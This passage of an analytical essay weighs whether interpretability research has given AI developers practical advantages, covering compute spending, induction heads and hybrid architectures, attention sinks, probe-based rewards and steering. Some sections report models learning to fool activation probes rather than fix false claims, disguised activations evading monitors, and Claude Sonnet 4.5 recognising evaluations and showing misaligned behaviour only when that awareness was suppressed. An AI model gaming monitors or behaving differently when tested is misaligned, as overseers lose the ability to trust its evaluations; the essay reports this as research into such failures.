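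Comparing two companies provides weak evidence because they differ in much besides interpretability. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You of the research group Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year. Anthropic's faster growth could have raised its scores without any help from interpretability. But if Anthropic had less compute than OpenAI when it trained its models, matching OpenAI's results would mean that it got more from each dollar, and interpretability would be one possible reason among many.

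Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic also doesn't isolate the effect of interpretability, because OpenAI has done such research itself, including the 2023 neuron project that Cammarata started there, and can read what Anthropic publishes. For years Anthropic pursued the research mainly for safety, so a lack of commercial results may mean that nobody was looking for them.

Anthropic has also published figures on how it divides its compute. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes such figures as a way for the public to follow what developers are doing. About 6% of the company's research and development compute went to safety work in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. A sceptic could argue that even the developer most committed to understanding its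 models uses the great majority of its research compute for other work.

The figure is weak evidence because it has no separate entry for interpretability. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* that Anthropic calls the estimate conservative. The estimate excludes work that improves both safety and capability, which would include any interpretability work that made models better. Anthropic also notes that safety research generally needs less compute than training a frontier model, so safety research could take up a small share of compute but a large share of staff time.

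### Whether a short explanation can exist

Under the arguments so far, understanding might still become useful one day. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott doubt that researchers can get the mechanistic understanding they want. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they compare models to the weather. Meteorologists don't forecast a storm by following every molecule, because in a system with so many interacting parts the useful patterns are at a higher level. Hendrycks and Hiscott see no reason to assume that a model reasons in steps a person could follow.

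One argument is that an advanced model is too large to capture in an explanation a person can keep in mind. The model's parameters fill terabytes, while such an explanation is about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, which makes it at least a billion times smaller. According to this argument, if such a short description captured what the model does, engineers could probably build a far smaller model that did the same thing. Shortening the description also means leaving out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

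This is a good argument against explaining a whole model in a paragraph, but few commercial uses require that. When Claude answered an English prompt in Russian, the researchers needed to explain only that mistake, and "the training data contained faulty examples" is a short explanation. A developer could benefit from many such explanations without ever having a complete account of the model. The argument is a stronger objection to Amodei's hope of firm limits on a model's errors, because those limits do depend on the rare cases.

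Hendrycks and Hiscott treat the possibility of a much smaller model as a reason to doubt that short explanations exist, but they don't pursue what it implies for developers. It would give a developer a reason to look for such explanations, because anyone who found even a partial simplification could sell the same model at a lower price. Tigges and colleagues switched off 92% of neuron activations in the expert blocks of one model with little loss of performance, which suggests that a model uses only a small part of itself on any one word. Different words need different parts, however, so a developer can't simply delete the rest.

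Hendrycks and Hiscott support the theory with a list of disappointing results, and they call the returns on all this work "roughly nonexistent". A 2020 study tested saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered to a decision, and found that the maps barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the model with random values. In 2021, researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but on another dataset it responded to quite different ones. In 2023, DeepMind spent months studying a single task in Chinchilla, and the components it identified worked less well after a slight change in the format of the question. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

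Interpretability researchers have since conceded part of the criticism. Google DeepMind, for example, has moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Cammarata disputes another part, the claim that neurons typically respond to unrelated things. His evidence postdates the critique and is fairly strong for single neurons, but it doesn't address the point about complex systems, which concerns how neurons work together.

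Hendrycks and Hiscott favour representation engineering, which still works with a model's internals. It looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and then strengthens or suppresses them, as steering does. Hendrycks and his collaborators have used it to make models more honest and more resistant to attack, and to remove dangerous knowledge. If Hendrycks and Hiscott are right, a developer could still gain an edge from access to a model's internals, through tools like probes and steering, but would waste money trying to trace mechanisms.

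### Safety without looking inside

Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher and co-author of *AI Snake Oil*, takes a milder position. In a 2025 interview with VentureBeat, he said that interpretability is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for models to behave safely. Many of the most effective protections, such as filtering a model's responses, don't involve its internals. He also rejects what he calls the "fallacy of inscrutability", the idea that people can't responsibly use or regulate a system unless they understand its inner workings. For most technologies, evidence that they perform reliably under real conditions is enough. Doctors, for example, prescribed aspirin for some 70 years before pharmacologists worked out how it relieves pain.

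Kapoor adds that what a model can do depends on the access people give it. A company that worries about a model's judgement can deny it access to the payment system, even if nobody understands how the model reaches its decisions.

Amodei answers that outside controls deal with failures people have already thought of, whereas looking inside a model might reveal whole classes of problems at once. He offers this as a hope, and the tools of late 2026 can't yet do it reliably. The line between outside controls and looking inside has also blurred a little in practice, since Google's probes for Gemini are filters that use the model's activations.

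Even if Kapoor is right that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety, it could still give a developer an edge by making safety cheaper or easier to demonstrate. But Kapoor's claim rules out the strong version of Amodei's argument, that customers in finance or medicine can't use a model at all until somebody can see inside it.

### Trial and error by AI agents

AI agents now do much of the work of AI research, which seems at first to favour the sceptics. If experiments become very cheap, a developer can try many approaches and keep the ones that work, with less reason to understand them.

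*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a simple model in which progress in AI software comes from trying ideas and seeing which ones work. Researchers, human or artificial, supply the ideas and write the code, and compute runs the tests. In a version Tadepalli takes from Ryan Greenblatt, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If agents increase labour tenfold and the company has no more chips, progress speeds up only about 3.5 times, because there isn't enough compute to test all the extra ideas. After adjusting for the growth in Anthropic's research compute, Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the company's recent acceleration, compared with the 80% figure he attributes to METR's report.

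Agents therefore make the labour in an experiment much cheaper than the compute. That should help interpretability at least as much as it helps trial and error, because much interpretability work, such as tracing circuits, has been slow and manual. Tigges and colleagues have already used agents for part of it.

Understanding could also save compute by showing which experiments aren't worth running. If it let a company skip half its experiments and learn just as much, that would be like doubling its compute, which in this model makes progress about 37% faster. But agents that choose experiments well may save as much compute without interpretability. Good judgement about experiments is recipe knowledge, and agents are taking on more of the work that calls for it. IT之家 reports that by August 2026 Claude was leading about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, up from less than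 1% in February. Leading here means that Claude does most of a task from high-level instructions and people only supervise. The figure doesn't measure how well Claude chooses experiments.

Mistakes by agents may be a bigger problem for interpretability than for ordinary experiments. A developer can check a claim about a new training method by running the method and measuring the error. An explanation of what a neuron does can sound convincing but be wrong, and checking it takes a further experiment. Until these checks are routine, unreliable agents will produce more usable training methods than usable explanations.

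## Whether understanding has produced better architectures

If understanding how models work helps people design them, someone should have built a better architecture by studying the internals of an earlier model. The two best candidates involve attention, the part of the Transformer that moves information between tokens. Research on induction heads, a circuit that repeats patterns from earlier in a text, influenced several attempts to find a replacement for attention that needs less compute. Research on attention sinks, tokens that receive a lot of attention for no obvious reason, preceded small changes to attention itself. How well each case supports the claim depends on whether the explanation came before the experiment, and whether developers would have found the design without it.

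An attention layer contains many heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head computes a query, a key and a value, which are short lists of numbers. It compares the current token's query with the key of every token so far, and the closeness of the match with token i gives a score sᵢ. A formula called softmax turns the scores into weights:

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The head's output is the average of the values, weighted by wᵢ. Because a head compares every token with all the tokens before it, doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work.

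### The induction circuit

Suppose a model reads A 4 B 3 C 6 A and has to predict the next token. The only clue is that 4 followed A last time. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how two attention heads in different layers use this clue. The first head copies information about each token into the token after it, so the activations for 4 record that A came just before. At the final A, the second head, called the induction head, attends mostly to the token that came after the earlier A, which is 4, and raises the probability that 4 comes next. The same two steps work for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in the training data.

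Olsson and her co-authors at Anthropic, including Amodei, argued that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to predict better as it reads more of a text. They found that in 34 Transformers, the heads formed early in training, just as in-context learning improved sharply. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement shifted too. Disabling the heads in small models removed much of the in-context learning, but for large models they had only correlational evidence.

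*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later filled part of that gap. When researchers switched off all the induction heads in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, the models fell to chance on a task with made-up sequences. Switching off the same number of other heads did little. A model with 3 billion parameters got much worse without its induction heads but stayed above chance. Induction heads are therefore well established as the mechanism for repeating patterns, but there is less evidence that they produce most in-context learning in the largest models.

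### From the circuit to H3 and Hyena

By 2022, several groups were looking for a cheaper alternative to attention. One option was the state space model, which keeps a summary of fixed size and updates it at every token:

new summary = F × old summary + G × new token

F and G are matrices that the model learns in training. The computation required grows only slightly faster than the length of the text, but these models predicted language less well than Transformers.

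Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used the induction-head research to work out why. They took two small tests that Olsson and colleagues had connected to in-context learning. In the induction test, a model must recall the token that came after a special marker. In associative recall, it reads pairs such as A 4 B 3 C 6, then sees one of the keys again and must give its partner. Existing state space models did poorly on both. Fu and colleagues concluded that the models couldn't reliably remember a token that followed a particular event, or compare tokens across a text, and they designed a layer called H3 to do both:

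output = Q ⊙ SSM₂(SSM₁(K) ⊙ V)

Q, K and V act roughly as query, key and value, SSM₁ and SSM₂ are state space models, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The computation closely resembles that of the two heads. SSM₁ holds the last few tokens, so A is still available when the model reads 4. Because 4 follows A, multiplying by V passes 4 to SSM₂, which stores it. When A appears again, multiplying by Q retrieves 4.

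Fu and colleagues then compared small models on the two tests and on ordinary web text. Perplexity is prediction error expressed as a number of equally likely options, as in the Chinchilla example, so lower is better.

| Design | Induction test | Recall test | Perplexity on web text | Perplexity with two attention layers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (state space) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | not reported |
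| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | not applicable |

The fourth column is good evidence for designing from an explanation, but the last column weakens that evidence. In the fourth column, a finding about trained models led to a test, the test exposed a weakness, and a layer built to fix that weakness nearly matched the Transformer. In the last column, where the models had two ordinary attention layers, Gated State Spaces came within 0.2 of H3 despite failing the induction test, and both beat the Transformer. A developer who had simply tried mixing the two kinds of layer would have got nearly all the benefit. Fu and colleagues call their hybrid's success surprising, so their analysis had not led them to expect it.

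*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli et al., 2023) took the same approach further, with a set of tests "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability". Its design, Hyena, replaces attention with long convolutions, which weight earlier tokens by how far back they are. A Hyena model with 335 million parameters predicted text as well as a Transformer while using 20% less training compute.

### Passing the test and failing on real text

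In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 models and found that designs like H3 and Hyena still trailed attention on real text, despite near-perfect scores on the recall test. Tokens that completed a pair seen earlier in the same text but rare in the training data made up 6.4% of the text and accounted for 82% of the gap. For example, if a passage has already explained that "Hakuna Matata" means "no worries", a model should be able to supply "worries" the second time. A Transformer with 70 million parameters predicted such tokens better than a Hyena model with 1.4 billion.

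The original test was too easy because it had only a few symbols and one question, always at the end. Real text requires many recalls over varying distances with a large vocabulary, so Arora and colleagues wrote a harder version in which a model reads A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2 and then has to give the number that followed each of A, C, F, E and B. Attention solved it with 64 numbers per token at every length they tried. Designs like Hyena needed about as many numbers per token as there were tokens in the text, because their convolutions look back the same distances in every text, while the distance back to the earlier A varies.

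Adding three attention layers solved the problem. At about 350 million parameters, the hybrid reached a perplexity of 8.59, against 9.44 for the Transformer, with 18% less compute. Perplexity was 9.54 when the researchers applied those three layers only to tokens that had already appeared in the text, and 12.94 when they applied them to tokens chosen at random. Attention therefore helped mostly by improving recall. This explains why hybrids work, but Fu and colleagues had built a working one a year earlier. Arora and colleagues note that earlier work had shown hybrids to be effective without explaining why.

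Their diagnosis only compared how well different models predicted different tokens, so it also didn't require looking inside a model. The recall test didn't depend on interpretability either. Researchers had used versions of it on neural networks since at least 2014. Olsson and colleagues added a reason to think the test mattered for language, and the H3 and Hyena papers both cite them for it.

### Mamba and the hybrids of 2025 and 2026

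In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) used the induction test and a similar copying test to identify another weakness in earlier state space models. These models applied the same update rule to every token, so they had no good way to store 4 and skip a filler word. Mamba makes parts of the rule depend on the token it is reading. A 3-billion-parameter version matched Transformers twice its size and generated text five times as fast as Transformers of similar size.

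Tri Dao also worked on H3 and Hyena, so the influence of induction heads on Mamba is easy to trace, but how much that influence mattered is less clear. Gu and Dao call their selection mechanism "quite natural" and connect it to the gates in older recurrent networks and to partial attempts by others. The main obstacle had been speed, because a changing rule prevents the use of the fast convolution methods that earlier models relied on. Gu and Dao solved this with an algorithm that makes better use of a chip's memory, which studying trained models would not have given them.

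Several companies now release hybrids. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) lists Nvidia's Nemotron-H, Moonshot's Kimi Linear, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and IBM's Granite-4.0-H. The Granite models in that study have 40 layers, of which four use attention and the rest Mamba-2, Mamba's successor. In Qwen3.5, one layer in four uses attention. Hybrids are meant to keep attention's precise recall while doing less of its computation.

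These hybrids were already on the market when Zeng and colleagues worked out how they recall information. The researchers gave a model a list of eight pairs such as "mango=wood" and asked for one of the values. The attention layers look up the answer, as earlier work had suggested, but the layers before them, which use less compute, build the query that determines what to look up. When the researchers copied the output of one block of these earlier layers from a prompt about one key into a prompt about another, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model answered the first prompt's question in 97 to 99% of cases. Granite, a rival's model, got up to 94% of answers right with Qwen's block in place of its own, without any retraining.

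They suggest that designers could use such findings to identify which layers a hybrid can do without. But a designer who knew only the recall circuit would have missed the harm from one change they tested. When they replaced the mixing step in the first block with a much simpler operation on each token separately, recall stayed at 100%, but perplexity on ordinary text rose from 10.6 to 44.7.

Theory has mostly followed practice here too. *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* (2026) proves that a model with one Mamba layer and two attention layers can solve a form of associative recall 99% of the time. *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) treats which layers should keep full attention as a central open question. In November, *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reported that none of its hybrids, which had several shares of attention, could reliably combine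 two facts to reach an answer. It also gives recall as one concrete reason to keep some attention layers.

The recall test has lasted longer than H3 or Hyena. *Bilateral Log-Linear Attention* (2026) introduces a design that recalls 90.3% of answers with 128 pairs to remember, against 48.5% for Mamba-2 and 99.4% for a Transformer. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) uses the same test to compare other layers that need little compute. The test models can be tiny (the first paper's have two layers), so a designer can discard a bad idea before starting a large run. That partly addresses the problem Gundlach and colleagues raised, that small experiments often miss what matters at scale. A good score is less informative than a bad one, as the results for H3 and Hyena had already shown.

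Anthropic funded and published the original research on induction heads. Alibaba, IBM, Nvidia and Moonshot are the companies known to sell models derived from it. Anthropic may use something similar in Claude, but no public evidence suggests that it has benefited more from the research than those companies have.

### Attention sinks

Softmax weights always add up to one, so an attention head can't ignore every token. When a word appears for the first time, an induction head has no earlier occurrence to attend to, but it must still distribute its weight. If four tokens each have a score of 0, each gets a weight of 0.25, and the head outputs an average of four irrelevant values. Trained models usually avoid this by putting the spare weight on the first token of the text, where it does little harm. Xiao and colleagues described this pattern in 2023 and called such tokens attention sinks.

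A simple change to the formula makes the workaround unnecessary. Each head gets one more learned number, b, in the denominator:

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(b) + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ))

With b = 3, exp(b) is about 20, so each of the four tokens gets a weight of 1/24, or about 0.04. The weights now add up to only 0.17, so the head adds very little to the model's activations. If one token is a real match with a score of 6, it still gets a weight of 0.95, so the head can pass on that token's information.

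The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash both include a term of this kind. It also describes an experiment that supports the explanation. When researchers gave each head its own learned key and value to absorb spare attention, the sinks disappeared. This suggests that heads had been using the first token because the architecture gave them nowhere else to put spare attention.

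In this case the explanation came about two years before the remedy, which follows directly from it, so the extra term is a clearer case of design from understanding than any of the hybrids. It is also a small change, and its value to OpenAI is hard to judge because gpt-oss combines it with many other choices. An engineer could have thought of it without examining a model, since the formula shows that a head can't give zero weight to everything. Looking inside models revealed how much attention was wasted. The theory is still being worked out, and *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) argues that ordinary softmax makes sinks unavoidable for some tasks.

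### Gated attention

The Qwen team at Alibaba approached the problem from the other direction. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiply a head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the current token:

gated output = Y ⊙ σ(XW)

Y is the head's output, X is the current token's activations, W is a learned matrix, and σ is a function whose output is between 0 and 1. When the gate is near 0, the head contributes almost nothing, regardless of which tokens it attended to.

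The researchers started partly from an existing design that used gates to choose between several "experts" inside an attention layer. It kept much of its advantage when they cut the number of experts to one, which suggested that the gate itself was helping, since there was nothing left to choose. They then compared more than 30 variants, with gates in five positions and of several types, in models with 15 billion parameters. The best position was straight after the attention step, where a gate reduced perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761. Using the same 201 million extra parameters for more attention heads reduced it only to 5.953. A smaller version with one gate per head added 1.6 million parameters and reached 5.792. In smaller models, gating also kept training stable at a learning rate that made the ordinary model fail.

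Qiu and colleagues looked for the reason only afterwards. Without a gate, the first token received 46.7% of all attention on average, a concentration known as an attention sink. With the best gate, it received 4.8%. Their other measurements suggest that much of the improvement comes from something other than removing the sink. A gate shared by all the heads left 30.1% of attention on the first token and still gave about 85% of the improvement in perplexity. A gate that could never go below 0.5 left the sink almost intact, at 45.1%, and gave nearly half of the improvement. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to the gate's position between two linear steps in attention. Without a gate, the two steps are equivalent to a single, more limited step, and the gate removes that limitation. Putting a standard normalisation there instead, with almost no extra parameters, gave about two-thirds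 of the improvement.

Sinks may matter more for long texts. At up to 32,000 tokens, models with and without the gate scored about the same on a test of long documents. When Qiu and colleagues extended both models' context windows to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ordinary one 31.7. They suspect that sinks adapt badly to the extension, but acknowledge having no rigorous explanation.

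Gated attention is therefore mainly a product of trial and error, with some good analysis afterwards. Understanding model internals had also offered a way to reach it. In 2023, Bondarenko and colleagues added gates that let attention heads do nothing, aiming to remove the extreme activations that make models hard to compress. Qiu and colleagues call this the work closest to their own, but it covered smaller models of a different type. Others had gated attention for different reasons and found gains. Since several lines of work led to similar designs, somebody would probably have found this one before long.

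Chris Potts, the Stanford researcher who was unimpressed by Cammarata's essay, gives interpretability more credit. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, he argues that the study of attention sinks and extreme activations has led to "numerous fundamental improvements", and that even informal work of this kind counts as interpretability. He is right on a broad definition, because measuring where attention goes means looking inside the model. But these measurements are much simpler than tracing a circuit, so they are a better argument for giving designers good measurement tools than for a large programme of reverse-engineering.

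### The argument about publishing

H3 worried some people who work on AI safety. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) asked whether interpretability findings might speed up AI capabilities more than they help make AI safe. The induction-head research had been a core motivation for two recent capabilities papers, as the researchers who wrote them confirmed. Hobbhahn and Chan found very few other gains that came from interpretability, and they thought most progress had come from high-level insights and trial and error. They worried about what would happen as the tools improved, because a tool good enough to make models safe would probably also help people make them stronger. Since nobody can take back a published idea, they recommended showing the riskiest findings to a small, trusted group first.

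The researchers they consulted disagreed. Neel Nanda thought that trying to predict indirect effects would paralyse a field that needed to grow, and that interpretability had made little difference so far because researchers weren't yet good at it. Stephen Casper said that making a model more interpretable usually makes it less capable, and that research too dangerous to publish is often not worth doing. Nate Soares wanted a large community that shared results only among its members. A contributor identified only as Lucius expected safety to require understanding models well enough to write one as good as GPT-2 by hand, and saw a high risk that this knowledge would bring massive gains in capability.

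In the comments on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, one reader argued that publishing helps interpretability more than capabilities because far fewer people work on it. Another quoted the view that software tools become good through use by thousands of people, which secrecy would prevent. A third guessed that Anthropic supported the research partly for a possible edge in capabilities, but others doubted that the interpretability team was under much pressure to provide one. The commercial use Amodei later proposed for interpretability was explaining models to customers, not designing them.

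A separate 2023 post, *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, examined H3 and Hyena and judged it unlikely that architectures of this type would become the state of the art. One commenter on the post knew of no advance inspired by interpretability that had survived scaling up. That is no longer quite true, since Mamba-2 layers make up most of a commercial IBM model. On the public evidence, the larger fear has not come true. The hybrids process long texts more efficiently, but they still depend on the attention layers that Transformers already had, and developers might well have found the hybrid designs by experiment.

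A developer that followed Hobbhahn and Chan's advice and withheld a finding for safety reasons would also have kept it from its rivals. Outsiders can't tell whether any developer has done this with a discovery about architectures, so the published cases may understate what understanding has contributed. Secrecy would also have deprived the developer of outside researchers' help. Researchers at Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Princeton turned Anthropic's account of induction heads into tests and then into working designs, work that Anthropic would have had to do alone if it had kept the circuit secret.

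## Whether internal signals improve training

Developers train and retrain models far more often than they adopt a new architecture, so an internal signal that made training cheaper or more reliable could be worth a lot to them. But to give a developer an edge, a method that reads or alters activations has to work better than the black-box alternatives, which are strong. A developer who dislikes something a model does can change the prompt, collect better examples, or train the model on scores that people or another model give its answers.

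### A probe as a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Scoring is easy in maths and programming, where a computer can check the result. Factual accuracy is harder to score, because a long answer about history can contain dozens of claims that each need looking up. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), all at Goodfire, used probes to avoid most of the looking up. Their experiment is the basis for Goodfire's claim to have halved a model's hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact.

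They started with Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters, and about 20,000 questions that call for long answers on subjects such as biology, law and history. The method works like this:

1. Gemma answers the questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable model with access to web search, picks out the checkable claims and labels each one as supported or false.
2. Two probes learn from these labels. One uses Gemma's activations to find claims in its text, and the other estimates the probability that a claim is false.
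3. When a claim looks false, Gemma gets a separate prompt asking whether it wants to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and it writes a response.
4. Two more probes, also trained on Gemini's labels, estimate the probability that a retraction or a correction has dealt with the problem.
5. Reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring responses more likely.

The reward for each response is

reward = legibility × relevance × p

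where p is the probability from the probe. The original Gemma judges legibility and relevance by reading the text. Because the three scores are multiplied, a response with a p of 0.9 still earns nothing if it is off the topic.

With the full system running, Gemma produced 58% fewer hallucinations. Of every 100 false claims the original model would have made, training alone prevented 10, and the system corrected or retracted another 13. Inserting the corrections into the answer while Gemma was still writing it prevented the other 35 by making the rest of the answer more accurate. The system also generated 32 candidate responses to each flagged claim and used the probes to choose among them, which makes it more expensive to run.

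Someone who used the trained model without the probes would therefore get a 10% reduction, well short of half. Training contributed more than that to the full system, because it also improved the corrections. With the same monitor and inserted corrections but no training, the reduction for the original Gemma was about 31%. Many errors still got through, because the monitor caught 56% of the trained model's false claims and the responses to 42% of the ones it caught were inadequate.

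The side effects were small. Scores on nine of ten standard benchmarks changed by a point or less, and the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. Gemma made 63.6 checkable claims per answer before training and 63.4 after, so it hadn't simply become vaguer. In rare cases, repeated insertions made an answer break down.

The saving is the most impressive part. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 computing rewards for the first 300 training steps, and they estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000. The $3,800 doesn't include the Gemini labels used to train the probes, and Gemini with web search is a very expensive alternative. A developer could instead train a small language model on the same labels to score the text, without using Gemma's activations.

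In the closest test of that kind, Gemma graded its own corrections from 1 to 10. The probes beat these grades by nearly 15 percentage points at picking the best of 256 responses, so Gemma's activations contain information about its mistakes that its written grades leave out. But the responses came from the untrained model, so the test doesn't show which signal would have trained a better model.

Other researchers are working on similar methods. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) lists several that take rewards from a model's activations, and notes that earlier work had not identified how the model organises this information. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) applies the idea to systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. As with Google's probes for Gemini, the saving comes mostly from access to the activations rather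 than from understanding them.

### Satisfying the probe without changing the behaviour

McGrath acknowledged a risk in Goodfire's method, that a model could learn to satisfy a probe without its behaviour improving. Suppose the model is rewarded when the probe's output, w·h, is high, where h is the model's activations and w is the probe's weights. The model can raise its reward by making fewer false claims, or by continuing to make them while shifting its activations to increase w·h. Both look like progress in the training log. In the second case, the developer is worse off than before, because the false claims continue and the probe no longer detects them. Prasad and colleagues trace this concern to Bailey and colleagues (2024), who found that disguised activations could get past defences that rely on reading them.

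To address this, they keep a frozen copy of the original Gemma, run the trained model's text through it, and apply the reward probes to the copy's activations. Changes to the trained model's own activations can't raise the score unless they change what it writes. The model could still find wording that produces misleading activations in the copy, which is one reason they also score legibility and relevance.

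The remedy seems to have worked. According to Gemini's checks, the trained model made fewer false claims, and the reward probes worked as well on its activations as on the original model's. Gemini had also supplied the labels for the probes, so the checks and the probes could miss the same errors, though the researchers audited samples by hand. They acknowledge that longer or harder training might still teach a model to evade the probes.

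The system for retrieved documents also used a frozen scoring model. Its designers suggest that future versions could keep the scoring model current by updating it as the trained model changes. Developers can also reserve some probes for testing, as McGrath proposed, or send uncertain cases to a more expensive checker. They still have to examine what the model does to know whether any of this has worked, so internal signals can reduce the amount of black-box evaluation they need but can't replace it.

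### Steering during training

Anthropic's persona vectors, introduced in 2025, use internal signals differently. They are meant to stop a model picking up an unwanted trait, such as telling users what they want to hear, while it learns something else. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how to build one. Starting from a description of the trait in ordinary words, an automated procedure collects activations from responses that show the trait and from responses that don't. The vector is the difference between the two averages:

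v = average(h with the trait) − average(h without it)

The developer takes the vector v from the layer where steering has the strongest effect. Adding αv to the activations while the model runs strengthens the trait if α is positive and suppresses it if α is negative.

A developer can subtract the vector after training has gone wrong, or add it during training to discourage the model from learning the unwanted trait. Suppose training on a set of flattering answers would push the activations two units along the flattery vector. If the developer supplies those two units, the model can fit the data without changing its own weights in that direction. When the developer removes the vector after training, most of the flattery should disappear. A related technique deletes chosen concepts from the activations during fine-tuning. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives this as an example of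 focused research.

Preventive steering takes little compute, and it could let a developer use data that would otherwise need cleaning. But it only helps with traits that somebody has thought to name, and the vector doesn't show why the data encourages them. In a black-box version of the same idea, the developer tells the model in every training prompt to flatter the user, then leaves the instruction out after training, so that the model learns to flatter only when told to. Steering would give a developer an edge only if it prevented the trait better than the instruction does.

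### Prompting against steering

The best-known comparison of steering with its alternatives went badly for steering. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, took versions of Google's Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters and tried to make them work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into their responses to ordinary instructions. They used 500 concepts for each layer they tested. A language model scored each response from 0 to 2 for including the concept (a), following the instruction (b) and fluency (c), and the scores were combined as

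overall score = 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. This formula lowers the score when steering is so strong that the model mentions the bridge but produces nonsense.

Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning. Sparse autoencoders did worse than difference-in-means, which, like the persona vector method, subtracts one average from another. The concepts came from the labels of sparse-autoencoder features, which should, if anything, have favoured sparse autoencoders.

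Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method could detect a concept in a text. Methods that read activations did best, with difference-in-means among the best of them, though sparse autoencoders again did poorly. So far, internals have been more useful for reading a model than for controlling it. Goodfire's probes fit this pattern, since they measured Gemma's output while ordinary reinforcement learning changed it. However, *AxBench* tested control only on finished models, so it provides little evidence about preventive steering during training.

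*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) has since overturned part of the result. Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that the features had poor labels, so they matched features to the tags users had put on Stack Exchange posts instead of relying on a language model's descriptions. They kept the features that clearly affected the model's output and tuned the steering strength for each one. Steering then came close to the *AxBench* score for LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning, but remained behind prompting.

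That is a real improvement, but it has two limitations. The new method needs labelled data, and the main attraction of sparse autoencoders was that they found features without labels. Jørgensen and Hansen also kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, whereas a developer who has to fix a particular fault can't swap it for one the tool handles better. They argue that prompting has an unfair advantage because models are trained to follow instructions. This is a reasonable scientific complaint, but a developer who wants the best result will use that advantage.

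### Why DeepMind's team changed direction

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged them mainly by how accurately they reconstructed activations from a few features. The team now calls this a tactical mistake in its post on pragmatic interpretability. Nobody knew how accurate the reconstruction had to be before the features became useful, so the team learned little from better scores.

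The team learned more from practical tasks. Probes that read a few sparse-autoencoder features generally coped no better with unfamiliar text than probes that read the raw activations, and in the harmful-intent test mentioned earlier they did worse. The team had expected them to do better because they would rely on meaningful concepts and ignore accidental patterns. Results were similarly poor when the team used sparse autoencoders to make models forget chosen information. Kramár and the rest of the team reported these findings in a 2025 update, *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*.

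The team still thinks sparse autoencoders are good for finding things nobody was looking for. Researchers have used them to discover, for example, that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or place. When researchers know what they want to study, the team thinks building a dataset for it works better than using a sparse autoencoder.

This experience led the team away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes research judged by "proxy tasks", which are objective tests on today's models that stand in for the real goal. Researchers try the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the model's written reasoning, and develop something more complicated only when those fail. They set a time limit on exploratory work and aim to know within two weeks whether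 an idea is promising.

The team's main example of success comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it had become good at recognising them. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. Sparse autoencoders did no better than the simpler vector. Nobody had reverse-engineered how Claude recognises a test, which the new standard does not require.

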